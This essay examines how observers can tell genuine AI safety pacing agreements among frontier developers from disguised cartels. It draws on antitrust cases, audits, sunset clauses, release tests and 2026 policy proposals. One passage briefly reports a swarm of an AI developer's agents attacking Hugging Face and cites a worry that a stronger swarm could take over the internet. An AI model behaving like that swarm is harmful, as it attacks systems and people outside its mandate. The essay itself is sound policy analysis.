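Researchers could spot the Nasdaq dealers' habit because they could see the dealers' quoted prices. Openness of that kind helps customers, newcomers and regulators judge an agreement. An agreement can also make its members more open to one another, for example by requiring each to report its training runs to the rest. A price cartel needs this openness among members, so an observer told that an agreement is "transparent" should ask who gets the information and what they can do with it.

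### Why a cartel wants to see its members' prices

Suppose two sellers agree on a high price, and each earns 400 a quarter by keeping to it. A seller that secretly discounts earns 600 a quarter until its rival notices, then 100 a quarter in the price war that follows. If the rival takes nine months to notice, the cheat earns 1,900 in the first year, compared with 1,600 for keeping the agreement. If the rival notices after six months, the cheat earns 1,400.

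Cheating in a cartel takes time to notice because a seller that loses orders can't tell whether a rival undercut it or customers are just buying less. Anything that quickly shows sellers one another's true prices makes cheating less attractive.

Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, seems to have done this by accident. In the early 1990s Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published their list prices but gave secret discounts averaging more than 25%. The Council thought builders would get better deals if they knew what others were paying. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them about once a quarter. For each plant and each of two common grades of concrete, it gave the list price, the average price charged and the average of the five lowest prices.

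*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for the two grades then rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. Around the Danish city of Aarhus, prices at four plants had differed from their average by as much as 30%. By the end of the study, all four were within about 2–4% of it, and the biggest discounts had disappeared.

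The timing also suggests that the newsletter raised prices. The Council released the January 1994 prices on April 8, and between April and July prices around Aarhus rose by 20–25%. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were mostly too far apart to compete.

A building boom could have had a similar effect, so Albaek and colleagues checked for one. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when the industry produced over 50% more concrete than in 1994, its plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement got cheaper. Albaek and colleagues concluded that the plants competed less because they could see each other's discounts.

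The study is small. It covers seven rounds of prices and has no figures from before 1994 or from regions the Council left out. The Council had older prices but refused to share them. Discounts may have been unusually deep in January 1994, soon after a recession, in which case some of the rise was a recovery. I still find the explanation convincing, mainly because prices moved together so soon after publication. The Council stopped publishing in 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

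Builders could read the same newsletter as the plants. But a typical builder had fewer than five plants close enough to deliver, and once the plants all charged about the same, the newsletter couldn't help builders find a lower price. So making information public doesn't by itself make it safe for competition. In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) explain that better information can help buyers choose and companies plan, but can also help companies collude.

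The concrete makers' trade association would have struggled to do the Council's job. A plant that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, so the others wouldn't have trusted its reports without expensive monitoring. The Council worked from invoices, so the plants could rely on it to check one another's prices.

For AI developers, the closest thing to a cartel member's secret discount is a model that turns out better than rivals expected. If a quarterly bulletin listed each developer's training schedule and latest test scores, the others could work out how long they could wait before releasing something better. Members of an honest pause also need to notice cheating quickly, so an observer can't tell from a system for reporting to one another whether the members want safety or profits.

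### What to publish

As a rule of thumb, the public should see whatever all the members already know. Publishing it does little to help them collude, because they learn nothing new from it. The main exception is information that would help an attacker.

| Information | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Full text of the agreement, including side letters | Everyone |
| Members, and how many applicants they rejected | Everyone |
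| What triggers a limit and what ends it | Everyone |
| Each decision, with its date, reasons and any dissents | Everyone, minus details that would help attackers |
| How to reproduce a dangerous result | The independent body, and developers whose models share the flaw |
| Test scores of unreleased models, computing records, training schedules | The independent body only |
| Prices, customers, sales forecasts | Nobody outside the company |

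If the American carmakers had published their 1955 agreement in full, anyone could have seen that no company was allowed to announce a smog device without the others' consent. Publishing the conditions that trigger a pause is useful later, when the members invoke them. For example, if an agreement allows a pause once a model can break into a hospital's network unaided, and the members pause because a model wrote a convincing phishing email, customers can point to the text and object.

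Dissents are valuable because members are often the first to know when a limit is no longer necessary. If three developers vote to extend a pause and the fourth writes that its model passed the safety test in March, outsiders learn something they could not have found out otherwise. The fourth developer should give its reasons but leave out its release plans. Several years without a dissent could mean that everyone agreed or that members were afraid to object.

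US law already requires some of this openness. When companies draw up voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, its section on *Voluntary agreements and plans* requires public notice at least seven days before each meeting.

Some information will leak under any agreement. When a limit begins, everyone learns that some developer's model reached the trigger, and in a group of four the others may guess whose. Leaving the developer's name out of the announcement can reduce the leak.

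### What an auditor can tell the members

Suppose four developers agree not to use more than 100 units of computing on a single training run until they have fixed a certain flaw. They use 40, 70, 95 and 130. An auditor reads the computing records at each company and reports that three complied and the fourth did not. The other members learn who broke the agreement but not by how much, and no developer learns whether a compliant rival used 40 units or 95.

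Extra details can easily undo this. If the auditor also published the total, 335, each developer could subtract its own use and learn the combined use of the others. In a group of two, that would be its rival's exact figure. Follow-up questions are worse, because if members could keep asking whether a rival had used more than some amount, seven yes-or-no answers would identify any whole number from 1 to 128. The members should therefore fix the auditor's questions before the audit starts. Delaying publication doesn't necessarily help either, since the Danish prices were typically three months old when they came out.

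A price cartel would also welcome a compliance audit, so an observer should look at what else the auditor checks. An auditor for a safety agreement should ask whether the danger behind the limit was real, whether it still exists, and whether the members have exchanged anything they didn't need to. A cartel would not want an auditor who might announce that the limit was unnecessary or who read the members' messages for talk of prices.

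An auditor that depends on the developers for next year's contract has a reason to keep finding their pause necessary. To reduce this incentive, an independent body could choose the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to dismiss it, even if the developers paid.

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would get the warning directly, so competitors wouldn't need to see one another's results. An evaluator would probably notice more if it worked inside the developer's offices, as some of the 2026 pacing proposals suggest.

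The 72-hour duty protects the public from a dangerous model, but it doesn't protect customers from a pause that continues after the reason for it has gone. To protect customers, an evaluator would also need a duty to tell the antitrust agencies if it found developers limiting something unrelated to the risk.

### Two ways to end a limit

A sunset clause ends an agreement or exemption on a set date unless somebody renews it, whereas a release condition depends on a safety finding rather than a date.

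Suppose several developers stop training more capable models in January because of a dangerous flaw, and the delay costs their customers $250 million a month. The pause could end after 12 months, or when a model passes a named test showing that the flaw is gone.

| What happens | Pause ends after 12 months | Pause ends when a model passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix the flaw in month 5 | Runs 7 months too long and costs customers $1.75 billion for nothing | Ends in month 5 |
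| Engineers fix the flaw in month 18 | Ends 6 months too early, while the danger remains | Ends in month 18 |
| Nobody manages to build a working test | Ends in month 12 | Never ends |

A careful agreement would use both terms because they fail in different situations. The pause would end as soon as a model passed the test. It would also end after 12 months unless an independent body found, from new evidence, that the danger remained, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the pause to continue.

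Members can defeat a sunset clause by routinely renewing the agreement. A one-year pause renewed five times harms customers as much as a six-year pause, but nobody has to defend six years at the start. Renewal is especially easy if the members vote on it themselves and don't have to present new evidence. They can also pick an end date that suits their business, such as the month when the slowest member's next model will be ready. A renewal can also remove the end date altogether, as it did in 1995 when governments indefinitely extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which originally had a 25-year term.

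A release condition is useful only if its test is well designed. Suppose a model's safeguard fails once in every 10,000 attacks, on average, and the test allows no failures. With 100 attacks, the model will pass about 99% of the time. With 100,000, it will pass about once in 22,000 tries. The safeguard is the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the number of attacks effectively decides whether the pause ends.

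Members who control the test can therefore prolong a profitable pause, at their customers' expense, by choosing the longer version or never running it. If they fear that an outsider is about to overtake them, they can switch to the short version and go back to racing, which exposes everybody to the danger that the pause was supposed to prevent.

The members should agree on the test and the pass mark before the limit starts, have an outsider run the test, and allow any developer to request it. A developer that passes should be free to resume immediately, without waiting for the others. Members may later have an honest reason to change the test, such as researchers finding a flaw in models that it misses. They should be able to name that flaw, and the new test should also apply to their existing models if those have it.

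### What the 2007 commission recommended

Antitrust exemptions can last for decades after the reason for them has gone. Congress created the Antitrust Modernization Commission in 2002 to review the antitrust laws. The *Introduction and Recommendations* of its 2007 report advises Congress to grant exemptions rarely. It says supporters of an exemption should have to show that the conduct would otherwise risk antitrust liability, that it serves a goal more important than the benefits of competition, and that no milder measure would achieve that goal.

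If Congress still wants an exemption, the Commission recommends that it first consider a limited one, such as limiting plaintiffs to their actual damages. It also recommends that every exemption expire after a set period unless Congress renews it. Before any renewal vote, the FTC would consult the Justice Department and report on the exemption's likely effect on competition.

The Antitrust Modernization Commission's *AMC Final Report* explains why an end date matters for an antitrust exemption. A few companies gain a lot from the exemption, while its cost is spread over many customers who each lose too little to complain. Companies therefore lobby for exemptions with little opposition. There were more than 30 exemptions at the time, and the Commission found that Congress had used sunset provisions "only very rarely". It held hearings on three exemptions and heard no compelling justification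 for any of them.

At each renewal, the Commission wanted Congress to ask whether conditions had changed, whether an alternative would harm competition less, and what the exemption had done. It also warned Congress not to pass a doubtful exemption on the grounds that it could reconsider later. I think this warning applies to AI, because an end date makes it easier to win support for a risky exemption. The FTC's chair told the Commission that the studies would take a lot of resources, so without extra money the report before renewal could become a formality.

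AI developers now argue that they need an exemption to be certain they won't be sued. The Commission rejected the same argument when ocean shipping companies made it. A witness said that the companies wouldn't even try some joint arrangements, such as sharing equipment at ports, without a guarantee, although the arrangements might well be legal. The Commission replied that hundreds of thousands of businesses manage the risk of a lawsuit every day.

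This is a good answer to shipping companies, but it's less complete for AI. If shippers don't share equipment, most of the cost falls on them and their customers. If a developer's lawyers stop it from warning a rival about a dangerous flaw, the people who get hurt may have no connection with either company. Developers therefore have a better case for legal protection when they share warnings than shippers had when they shared port equipment. This argument doesn't help developers much with a pause, where the legal risk comes from the restriction itself.

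The Commission wanted a full public record on every proposed exemption, but Congress may not follow that procedure. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to do this in September 2026. Congress is less likely to build a full record for a single provision in a large bill on another subject.

An end date for the exemption also doesn't settle how long each agreement under it can last. A five-year exemption could protect five one-year pauses or one five-year pause, so each pause needs its own end date. The law should also specify what happens to a pause that is still running when the exemption expires. Otherwise, honest developers might have to choose between abandoning the pause overnight and breaking the law.

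### How often sunset clauses end anything

Most of the evidence on sunset clauses comes from American states, which have used sunset laws to review their own agencies and programmes. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002). Some states later repealed theirs, and others changed them heavily. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* calls the research on their effectiveness mixed and says that enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s.

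Texas has kept its sunset system, and the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to about 7% of the reviews. It abolished another 54, about 9%, by merging them or moving their work elsewhere. Texas has probably reviewed many agencies more than once, so the share of agencies eventually abolished may be higher. The figures come from the body that runs the reviews, which has a reason to make them look good.

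Even when an agency or agreement expires, its functions can continue elsewhere. In 2025 Texas legislators let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery and charitable bingo to another department. Similarly, if developers ended a pacing agreement but put the same limits into a testing body's rules, customers would be no better off.

Reviews can still change programmes that survive them. Texas's alcohol regulator was working under laws largely unchanged since 1935 when the state reviewed it in 2018–19, and legislators cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Oregon makes nearly all its tax credits expire every six years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) reports that after a 2011 study of 18 of these credits, legislators let some little-used ones lapse and extended or redesigned others. Little-used credits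 are the easiest to end because few people will defend them. A few AI developers would fight much harder to keep an antitrust exemption worth billions to them.

A Mercatus Center study treats sunset reviews as a bargaining tool, because the threat of expiry gives legislators more influence over an agency. Congress could use an expiring exemption the same way, by refusing to renew it unless developers published their triggers or opened their audits. Developers would also lobby at every renewal.

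*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compared all 50 states, provides the most favourable evidence. It found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation. This doesn't contradict the Texas figures, because a state can cut rules without closing many agencies. But states that already dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt strong sunset laws, and a comparison between states can't easily separate the laws' effect from that of the existing attitude. According to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, earlier research lumped together sunsets for agencies, sunsets for rules and sunsets run by the executive branch.

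None of this research covers competitors renewing a private agreement. I expect an end date to have less effect there, because members of a pacing agreement would be deciding whether to keep an arrangement that may be making them money, while Texas legislators decide whether somebody else's agency survives. A cartel could still collapse because its members cheated, but that would have little to do with the end date.

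### Present, absent or nominal

A feature is nominal when the agreement has it on paper but the members can get round it.

| Feature | If it is present | If it is absent | If it is only nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms | Outsiders can check the rules, though members may also have a private understanding | A strong warning, because members already know the terms | A summary without triggers or side letters should count as absent |
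| Independent auditor | Members probably keep the agreement, which may be good or bad for the public | An honest pause will probably fail | Members choose and can dismiss the auditor, so its approval means little |
| Sunset clause | It caps the damage from a bad agreement but is weak evidence of motive | A warning, unless a release condition does the same job | Members renew without new evidence, so the limit is really permanent |
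| Release condition | The limit depends on the danger | A serious gap, because nobody has said what "safe enough" means | Members control the test, so they decide when the limit ends |

A feature is stronger evidence that an agreement is honest if a cartel would find it hard to accept. A cartel could easily accept an end date. Suppose 95% of honest agreements have one, and so do 70% of agreements that mainly protect their members. An observer who starts with even odds should raise the chance that the agreement is honest from 50% to only about 58% if it has an end date, and lower it to about 14% if it doesn't.

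A release test that the members can't control would be much harder for a cartel to accept. If half of honest agreements have one and a tenth of the others do, finding one raises the chance of honesty from 50% to about 83%, while its absence lowers the chance only to about 36%. All these percentages are invented, but in general an observer learns more from finding a feature that is hard to fake than from finding it missing. The reverse is true of features that are easy to fake.

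The best evidence that one of these features constrains the members is a case where it worked against their interests. For example, an auditor may have publicly reported a violation by one of the largest members, or a limit may have lapsed because its supporters couldn't produce new evidence. A new agreement won't have such a record, but an observer can check whether its terms let the members fire the auditor, renew the limit or rewrite the test without anyone else's consent.

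## What can an observer infer when much of an agreement is hidden?

An observer can read an agreement's terms only if the members wrote them down and published them. The American carmakers kept theirs secret for years. Other companies may not need any terms, because rivals that watch one another closely can all hold back without communicating.

### Holding back without agreeing

In what economists call tacit collusion, each company restrains itself because it expects the others to respond if it doesn't. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of two companies that make the same product for $10 a unit and would earn the most between them if both charged $25. They never talk, but both announce their prices publicly at the same moment in every period. The first company starts at $25. The second undercuts it and takes all the business,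 but eventually raises its price to $25 too. When one of them later tries $24.50, the other drops to $10, stays there for a long time and then returns to $25. After that, both charge $25 and split the customers.

Those customers pay what a cartel would charge, but the companies have promised each other nothing, so an observer has no terms to inspect. US law often can't reach this conduct, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Kovacic and colleagues point out that a court can't sensibly order companies to ignore their rivals' prices.

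AI developers could do the same with release dates. Suppose a developer has a better model ready in March but expects its main rival to release one within weeks of the launch. An early release would win few customers, and both companies would then have to run more expensive models for the same subscription fee. So both wait until September. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of a disaster can also make a leader hold back without any agreement, and this kind of waiting looks the same from outside.

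Companies that buy in bulk can make tacit collusion harder. Unlike people buying toothpaste, who take the price on the shelf, they ask for bids, play sellers off against each other and threaten to bring in a new supplier. Kovacic and colleagues argue that if a high price survives this pressure, the sellers are probably communicating. In the 1990s only two companies, Roche and BASF, made one form of vitamin A, and even they needed an explicit agreement to raise the price to a monopoly level.

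Some of a developer's customers, such as chatbot subscribers, can't negotiate, but others can. A bank, for example, can offer a three-year contract to whichever developer will supply a stronger model this spring. If all four leading developers turn the bank down, commercial reasons alone are a poor explanation for the delay. Either each of them really thinks the stronger model is dangerous, or they have promised one another not to sell it.

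### How courts infer an agreement

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused four regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence included a chief executive's remark that competing in a neighbour's territory might "turn a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed, because plaintiffs must state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement even to start a case.

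The justices in *Twombly* were partly worried about the cost of discovery, the stage at which companies have to hand over internal documents. But their ruling means that customers need signs of an agreement before they can see the documents most likely to prove one. Both sides in the case accepted that it would be a good enough sign if several competitors made the same complex and unprecedented pricing change at the same time for no other apparent reason. For AI developers, a close equivalent would be four companies adopting the same unusual cap on training runs in one week, with no incident to explain it.

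Customers who get past that stage face a stricter test. In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp* (1986), American television makers accused 21 Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for about two decades to sell at a loss and drive the American firms out of business. The Supreme Court said that plaintiffs need evidence "that tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies acted independently, and even stronger evidence if the alleged conspiracy makes no economic sense. It doubted that companies would lose money for 20 years in the hope of earning it back later. Developers accused of a joint slowdown would struggle to make that argument, because cutting a training run saves money immediately.

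Developers can also make an agreement without meeting in private. Kovacic and colleagues cite a 1939 case about film distributors, in which the Supreme Court found it enough that competitors knew of a proposed joint plan and went along with it. If one developer publicly offers to stop training when the others do, and they then stop, a court might find an agreement in their public statements.

Judges usually decide these cases by looking for plus factors, but Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts list them without saying which matter most. They propose ranking each factor by how much more often it appears in cartels than in competitive markets. For example, a cartel may stop rewarding its salespeople for winning market share, so that they stop taking business from other members. If 15% of cartels did this and only 0.1% of competing groups did, the factor would have a strength of 150.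 Stable market shares might appear in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, for a strength of only 3.3. An observer who initially thought a cartel was 25% likely would raise that to 98% after seeing only the change in sales rewards, or to 53% after seeing only the stable shares.

Several weak factors can together make a strong case. If three independent factors are each three times as likely to appear with a cartel as without one, observing all three would move an observer from even odds to 27 to 1 in favor of a cartel. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, argues that federal courts increasingly ignore this combined weight by considering each piece of evidence alone and dismissing it because it doesn't prove the case by itself.

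Kovacic and colleagues designed their ranking to tell an agreement from independent decisions. Its strongest factors include cutting production while demand and profits are high, and knowing details of a rival's business that the rival had no reason to reveal. An honest pacing agreement among AI developers would probably show both. The ranking can therefore help an observer work out whether developers have a hidden agreement, but the observer needs other evidence to judge whether that agreement is a cartel.

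### What statistical screens catch and miss

Competition authorities also search for cartels with statistical tests called screens. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) distinguishes structural screens, which look for industries where collusion would be easy, from behavioural screens, which look for suspicious conduct. Brazil's authority, for example, uses a system called Cérebro to search public tenders for signs such as companies taking turns to win or submitting bids with similar wording. The authority opened its first investigation based on Cérebro's findings in 2018.

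A structural screen would give a mixed result for frontier AI. The industry's small number of leading companies and high barriers to entry make collusion easier, but its rapid innovation makes collusion harder. A pacing agreement would slow that innovation, so the industry would look more prone to cartels once the agreement began.

An observer using the behavioural approach could look for what Harrington and Imhof's *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (2022) calls a structural break, an abrupt change in the data that could come from a cartel forming or ending. A sudden gap in model releases would be one, but such a gap could also follow a frightening accident.

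False alarms are a problem for every screen, because most markets don't have a cartel. Suppose 20 markets out of 1,000 have one, and a screen catches 80% of cartels but wrongly flags 10% of the other markets. It will flag 16 markets with cartels and 98 without, so about six out of seven alarms are false. If the authority investigates only markets that a second, independent screen of the same accuracy also flags, it will investigate about 13 markets with cartels and 10 without. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several screens for this reason. However, the authority will now miss about seven cartels instead of four.

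Screens also can't distinguish explicit from tacit collusion, according to the OECD (2013). Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* adds that they may miss cartels in settings they weren't designed for. A procurement screen can draw on thousands of bids, while frontier developers each release only a few major models a year. The OECD's 2022 paper concludes that screens rarely prove a violation and mostly help authorities decide what to investigate.

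### Five signs to watch in AI

An observer can adapt these methods to five things frontier developers do. The methods' error rates for AI developers are unknown, so the signs are reasons to ask questions rather than proof.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Data an outsider could get |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers delay new models at once | The same incident alarmed them all, or chips arrived late | Release announcements and earlier public plans |
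| Their largest training runs stop growing | Power is short, or new methods need less computing | Suppliers' accounts, data-centre permits, satellite images |
| They stop hiring researchers to improve capability | Investors want savings, or AI tools do more of the work | Job advertisements, professional profiles, staff moves |
| They raise prices for existing models together | Chips or electricity cost more | Published price lists, but not private discounts |
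| They all refuse to supply the same outsider | The outsider is a security risk, or capacity is short | Terms of service, complaints, court filings |

An observer can learn more from release dates at the end of a slowdown than at the beginning. One incident may well lead four developers to stop releasing models in the same week, but they are unlikely to finish fixing their models in the same week. If they all start releasing again together, they have probably been following a common plan. The shared date may be part of an honest plan, so the observer should ask whether each model had passed a safety test by that date.

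Kovacic and colleagues consider a cut in output weak evidence of collusion during a recession, when any company might make one, and strong evidence when demand is high. This distinction is harder to apply to AI computing because developers can use many of the same chips to train models and to serve customers. A developer with many new subscribers might cut training on its own to keep up. An outsider can estimate how many chips a building holds but usually can't tell how the developer is using them, so computing is a poor sign of collusion by itself.

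An observer can learn more about purpose from hiring. Developers in either an honest pause or a cartel might stop recruiting people to build stronger models, but only an honest pause gives them much reason to recruit safety researchers instead. A promise not to hire one another's staff would be harder to excuse, since it holds down wages without making models safer. Former employees may also know whether several developers stopped at about the same time paying bonuses for beating a rival's test scores, which would resemble the change in sales rewards.

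Companies can coordinate price increases in public, so these need careful reading. In the vitamins cartel, about half of the price announcements came well before the new prices took effect, compared with 5% in an earlier period when collusion was unlikely. Advance notice let members see whether customers would accept an increase and withdraw it if not. A developer that announces in June that it will charge more from October may only be helping customers plan their budgets. That explanation becomes less likely if three other developers match the increase in July and their costs haven't changed. The economics of joint slowdowns suggests that a danger in unreleased models doesn't justify charging more for existing ones.

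Kovacic and colleagues describe an industry in which three large companies each hold about a third of the market and control an ingredient that a tiny competitor needs. If one of them refuses to sell it, another can profit by selling instead, so when all three keep refusing, they have probably agreed to. A start-up that can't get access to any leading model might be facing a similar agreement, or the developers might separately consider the start-up dangerous. An observer can check whether the developers supply customers that pose similar security risks but don't compete with them.

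### How a cartel can spoil the evidence

Suppose an observer knows that four developers have an agreement and thinks it equally likely to be genuine safety coordination or a cartel. The observer then sees three reassuring signs: hiring has shifted towards safety, prices for existing models haven't risen, and outsiders can still buy access. The table uses invented percentages for how often each type of agreement would show each sign.

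| Sign | Genuine coordination | Careless cartel | Ratio | Cartel that imitates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring shifts to safety | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Prices don't rise | 66% | 44% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.1 |
| Outsiders keep access | 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% | 1.5 |

If the signs are independent, the observer can multiply their ratios. When the alternative is a careless cartel, the product is 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the coordination is genuine, a probability of 90%. If the cartel instead knows what observers look for and imitates it, the ratios for the same three signs multiply to only 1.98, and the probability falls to about 66%.

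Competition authorities face the same problem, and the OECD reports that many keep their screens secret so that companies can't learn to avoid them. An outside observer of AI safety can't easily do that, because developers need to know what good conduct looks like. The observer can instead give more weight to signs that are hard to fake.

In the table, hiring loses most of its value as evidence because a developer can give product engineers a new job title. Access for outsiders holds up better because a cartel that keeps supplying its challengers risks losing customers to them. A developer could give stronger evidence by letting an auditor check what its safety researchers do, or by publishing safety methods that its rivals can use. Kovacic and colleagues make the related point that a cartel becomes less profitable and less stable when it tries to hide by avoiding the most incriminating conduct.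 Developers that hold down prices and supply challengers for years just to look honest are still cheating, but they do their customers less harm.

The result also depends on the assumption that the hiring and the access are independent. Perhaps both follow from a single order by the chief executive to look responsible, so that one never appears without the other. Then the access adds no evidence once the observer has seen the hiring, and even with a careless cartel the odds are 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

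Neither famous cartels nor the carmakers' cases can supply real percentages. Kovacic and colleagues add that the same sign can mean different things in different industries. For example, factories that make linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, run their machines at a single speed almost all year, so their shares of production stay stable without collusion.

### What each mistake costs

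A judgment of 66% doesn't settle what an authority should do, because that also depends on whether it would be worse to tolerate a cartel or to block coordination that the world needed. Kovacic and colleagues give a simple rule for balancing these harms. An authority should act only if the chance of guilt is higher than the harm of wrongly condemning an honest group, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of tolerating a cartel.

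In the earlier example of a cheap delay, a slowdown cut the chance of an accident by eight percentage points and cost customers 3. If the accident would cost 100, the slowdown prevents an expected loss of 8, so blocking it when it is needed costs the public a net 5. Allowing a slowdown that prevents no harm costs the public 3. The authority should therefore block the slowdown only if the chance that it is a cartel exceeds 5/(5+3), or about 63%.

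| Cost of an accident | Loss from blocking needed coordination | Loss from tolerating a cartel | Block if the chance of a cartel exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77 | 3 | 96% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

Imitation can change the decision. An official who expects an accident to cost 50 would allow the slowdown at a 10% chance of a cartel and block it at 34%. One who expects an accident to cost 100 would allow it at either probability. The decision also depends on what the cartel does. If its members also raised prices and cost customers 20 instead of 3, the 63% threshold would fall to 20%.

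As the top row shows, developers could use this reasoning to make almost any cartel look tolerable by exaggerating the possible catastrophe. The estimate of the hazard should therefore come from people who gain nothing from the slowdown. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake and give the catastrophe too little weight. An authority can fine a cartel and compensate its customers later, but it can do little about a catastrophe that has already happened.

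Courts don't adjust their standards this way from case to case. Kovacic and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 90% in a criminal case and just over 50% in a civil one. The 90% figure makes sense if convicting an innocent company does nine times as much harm as letting a guilty one go. In *Matsushita*, the Supreme Court worried that mistaken findings would discourage price cuts, which antitrust law is meant to encourage. Kovacic and colleagues think this worry matters less when companies are accused of raising prices or cutting output, and that lower standards of proof might suit those cases. Developers could reply that a mistaken finding against a pause would discourage caution, although the engineers' case suggests that a court might not count that as a harm.

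Kovacic and colleagues also suggest requiring less proof when a public agency only wants an order about future conduct, and more when private plaintiffs seek triple damages. By the same reasoning, an observer can take a step between tolerating an agreement and blocking it. At a 34% chance of a cartel, an agency could ask to see what the new safety researchers have been working on, which would be a small burden on the developers and might be very informative. Suppose the records show that most of them have been building products, and that this is three times as likely in a cartel as in a genuine safety agreement. The chance of a cartel would rise to about 60%. That is high enough for the official who expects an accident to cost 50 to stop the slowdown, but slightly too low for the official who expects it to cost 100.

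## How do the 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI fare under these tests?

Unlike the carmakers, AI developers have discussed slowing down mostly in public. Their chief executives have published essays, endorsed one another's views and signed a voluntary accord at the White House. No contract limiting how fast they work is known to exist. As of December 2026, an observer therefore has to judge a proposal, a few remarks about private talks, and what individual companies have done on their own.

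### From an essay to an accord

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking mainly for a law, which would not require competitors to agree on anything. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism.

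In July, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On September 12, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a more capable swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

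His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would first let independent evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step is the pacing agreement. In Holland & Knight's example of a checkpoint, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer continued. Developers could also cap the computing used in training, or restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

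Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

A waiver for conversations wouldn't cover everything in the second step of Amodei's plan. It would let two developers compare test methods, but it wouldn't protect an agreement to cap their training runs, because that restricts output. So the waiver is either too narrow for his plan or wider than his wording suggests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the wider version, which would let developers agree to limit the rate of progress and would give customers much more to lose.

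Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI (still called xAI in some sources), wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

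Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

Lehane's remark may be the most important evidence in the sequence, because it means the three companies were already working together in the weeks before Amodei published his essay. Felstead's analysis suggests they ran little legal risk if they compared ways to catch a misbehaving model. But if they discussed when each would release its next model, they exchanged competitively sensitive information.

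President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported that month.

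A company can hire an auditor and set up a committee without coordinating with its competitors, so doing so carries little risk of collusion. For the same reason, these measures couldn't keep a joint pause in place. The president's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits, because an exemption has to come from a statute.

### What embedded evaluators can and can't check

Companies have made the most progress on the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators at Anthropic would get a desk, a badge, a company computer and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, though Anthropic could remove sensitive information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

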